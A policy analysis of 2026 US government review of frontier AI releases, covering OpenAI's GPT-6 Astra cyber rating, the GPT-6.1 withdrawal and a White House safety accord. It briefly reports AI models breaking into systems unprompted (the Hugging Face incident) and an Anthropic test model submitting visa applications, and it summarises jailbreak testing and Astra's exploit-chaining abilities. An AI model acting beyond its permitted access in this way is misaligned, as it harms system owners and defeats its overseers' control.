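OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was much more dangerous than Sol, is the best-documented model to go through a government review after the framework was ready. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would test the model's abilities with "relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

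On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any of its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 73.5%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws used in the benchmark during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

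Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Sol had found pieces of such attacks in its own trials but never assembled them into a complete attack.

OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In the company's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

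The release began on 3 September. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* that the first users were a limited number of customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The company planned to add ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface over the following days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would also stop some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI had made the same point against the government's limits in June, but it accepted this drawback when it set its own limits on Astra.

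Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra before the release. In his published remarks, he did not name the agencies involved or describe what they found, but he said that working closely with the American and British "safety institutes" would become more important, which suggests that CAISI took part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, as outside evaluators of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

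On 7 August OpenAI was still saying it would test the model with government agencies, and the first customers got the model 27 days later. Unless officials already had access on 7 August, the review took less than the 30 days the order allows.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Rules for the review | None | A written framework, unpublished |
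| Source of the delay | Partly a White House request, partly OpenAI's own plan | OpenAI's decision, which it reported to the White House |
| Government testing | Before and during the preview | Before release |
| First customers | About 20 that officials had accepted | Customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
| Wider release | 13 days later | Planned for the following days |

Nobody has reported that officials approved Astra's first customers by name. They may have done so privately, since the framework lets them help choose trusted partners. If they did not, the government tested the model and OpenAI decided who could use it, which is the arrangement the company had wanted in June.

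Astra was the more dangerous model but faced fewer reported limits than Sol. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already delayed Astra by several weeks, so officials had less cause to ask for limits. They had also finished reviewing Astra before any customer got it, whereas they were still testing Sol in June. The contrast makes the June customer approvals harder to justify in hindsight, though officials could answer that Astra had stronger safeguards and that OpenAI had restricted access to its most dangerous functions.

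### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1

On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected the launch to be delayed.

OpenAI's June objection does not apply to the GPT-6.1 delay, although customers had to wait as they had for Sol. Officials had asked for the June limits, and OpenAI had to satisfy those officials before it could widen access. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because it judged that the model did not meet the company's own standard, and it could reverse that decision without consulting anyone.

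A chosen delay can be hard to tell from a requested one, because a company may hold a model back when it expects the Commerce Department to ask. It would help to know whether OpenAI had given GPT-6.1 to the government before 28 September, and whether officials had raised concerns. Unless evidence of that appears, OpenAI's account of its own decision is the best available.

The withdrawal also bears on OpenAI's wider argument that developers should decide when to release their models. OpenAI gave up a launch that no known law or order prevented, which shows that a developer can act on a bad result without a government veto. But OpenAI also sets the standard its models must meet. In August it said it was rewriting that standard, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

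In August OpenAI had also paused some of its work on future models, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that laboratories need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to. Freedman of Fathom thought market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

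### How the review measures up

The framework fails the test of published criteria. Officials have written some criteria down, but only some companies can read them. Those companies are better off than they were in June, while everyone else is in much the same position. The missing definitions also leave officials with most of their discretion, even towards the companies inside the process.

It does better on time limits. The 30-day cap gives developers a deadline to plan around, and Astra's release seems to have stayed within it. But the order puts no limit on the partner stage, and no public account explains what happens if officials have not finished by the thirtieth day. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model without penalty if the blueprint's own version of the test was not finished in time.

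It is harder to judge whether the government treated developers equally. All three leading laboratories had worked with it on recent models by the end of July. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. It was reasonable to consult these companies on a voluntary scheme that would mostly concern them, but they commented on rules that smaller competitors had not seen, and the rules apparently exclude open-weight developers. The government may also have treated the three differently, but nobody outside it can compare their reviews.

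The framework has no known way for a developer to contest a decision. A developer that disagrees with officials can launch anyway, but it may still need an appeal, because Kessler told Congress in July that his bureau had tools to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's pathway. After receiving an export-control letter, a developer could apply for a licence or go to court, so it might have to provoke a formal order before it could formally appeal.

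OpenAI got a repeatable process. It helped shape the draft, attended the briefing and took Astra through a review in about a month or less. Developers that officials have not briefed still face much of the uncertainty that OpenAI faced in June.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September the administration announced another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign.

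The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal safety team, an external auditor and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented the accord as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

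The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
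| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's commitments do not require a company to give the government a model for evaluation before release, wait for its approval or let it choose customers. A company could therefore meet every deadline and launch a model that CAISI had never seen.

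The accord addresses a different danger from the one that worried officials in June, who limited Sol mainly because people might misuse it. The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes accidents such as the Hugging Face incident, in which models broke into systems without any criminal asking them to.

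The accord has obvious gaps as a safeguard. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and the board meeting is only an aim. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, saw a loophole in the promise of outside assessment, in an article that included the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. But the question is fair, because an auditor that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it unless someone else sets the standard.

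OpenAI's June blueprint had also called for independent audits, but it proposed making them a legal requirement with enforceable consequences. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

A binding version could still affect releases indirectly. Officials might ask for a delay because of a bad audit or a missed standard, as they did in June because of Sol's abilities. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that slow reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they announced no penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The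 meeting started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

### What OpenAI has said about federal review since July

OpenAI's public remarks about government review became warmer over the summer. In September, Altman called the Astra review a "productive process". He noted it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He expected close work with government testers to matter more as models became more capable.

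This is consistent with what OpenAI wrote in June, when it asked for mandatory federal testing. Altman's "of course" also suggests that OpenAI now treats the voluntary review as a normal part of a launch. He did not say whether that was because the tests are useful or because skipping them would be risky.

OpenAI has said much less about approval. Altman did not endorse a government power to choose customers or stop a launch in his September remarks, and signing the accord did not commit the company to one. OpenAI also does not appear to have repeated its June complaint about Astra, probably because officials had not done the same thing again, at least in public. Its objection to release approval has not visibly changed, but a better test would be if officials asked it to remove customers from a future release or delay a model it considered safe.

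OpenAI has been less consistent about openness. In July Lehane criticised "an undefined federal process", and seven weeks later Altman praised a review whose rules the public could not read. OpenAI has seen the framework, so it may think the process is now defined well enough. It does not appear to have joined the calls to publish the framework, although publication would give other developers some of the standards, timelines and procedures that Lehane had asked for.
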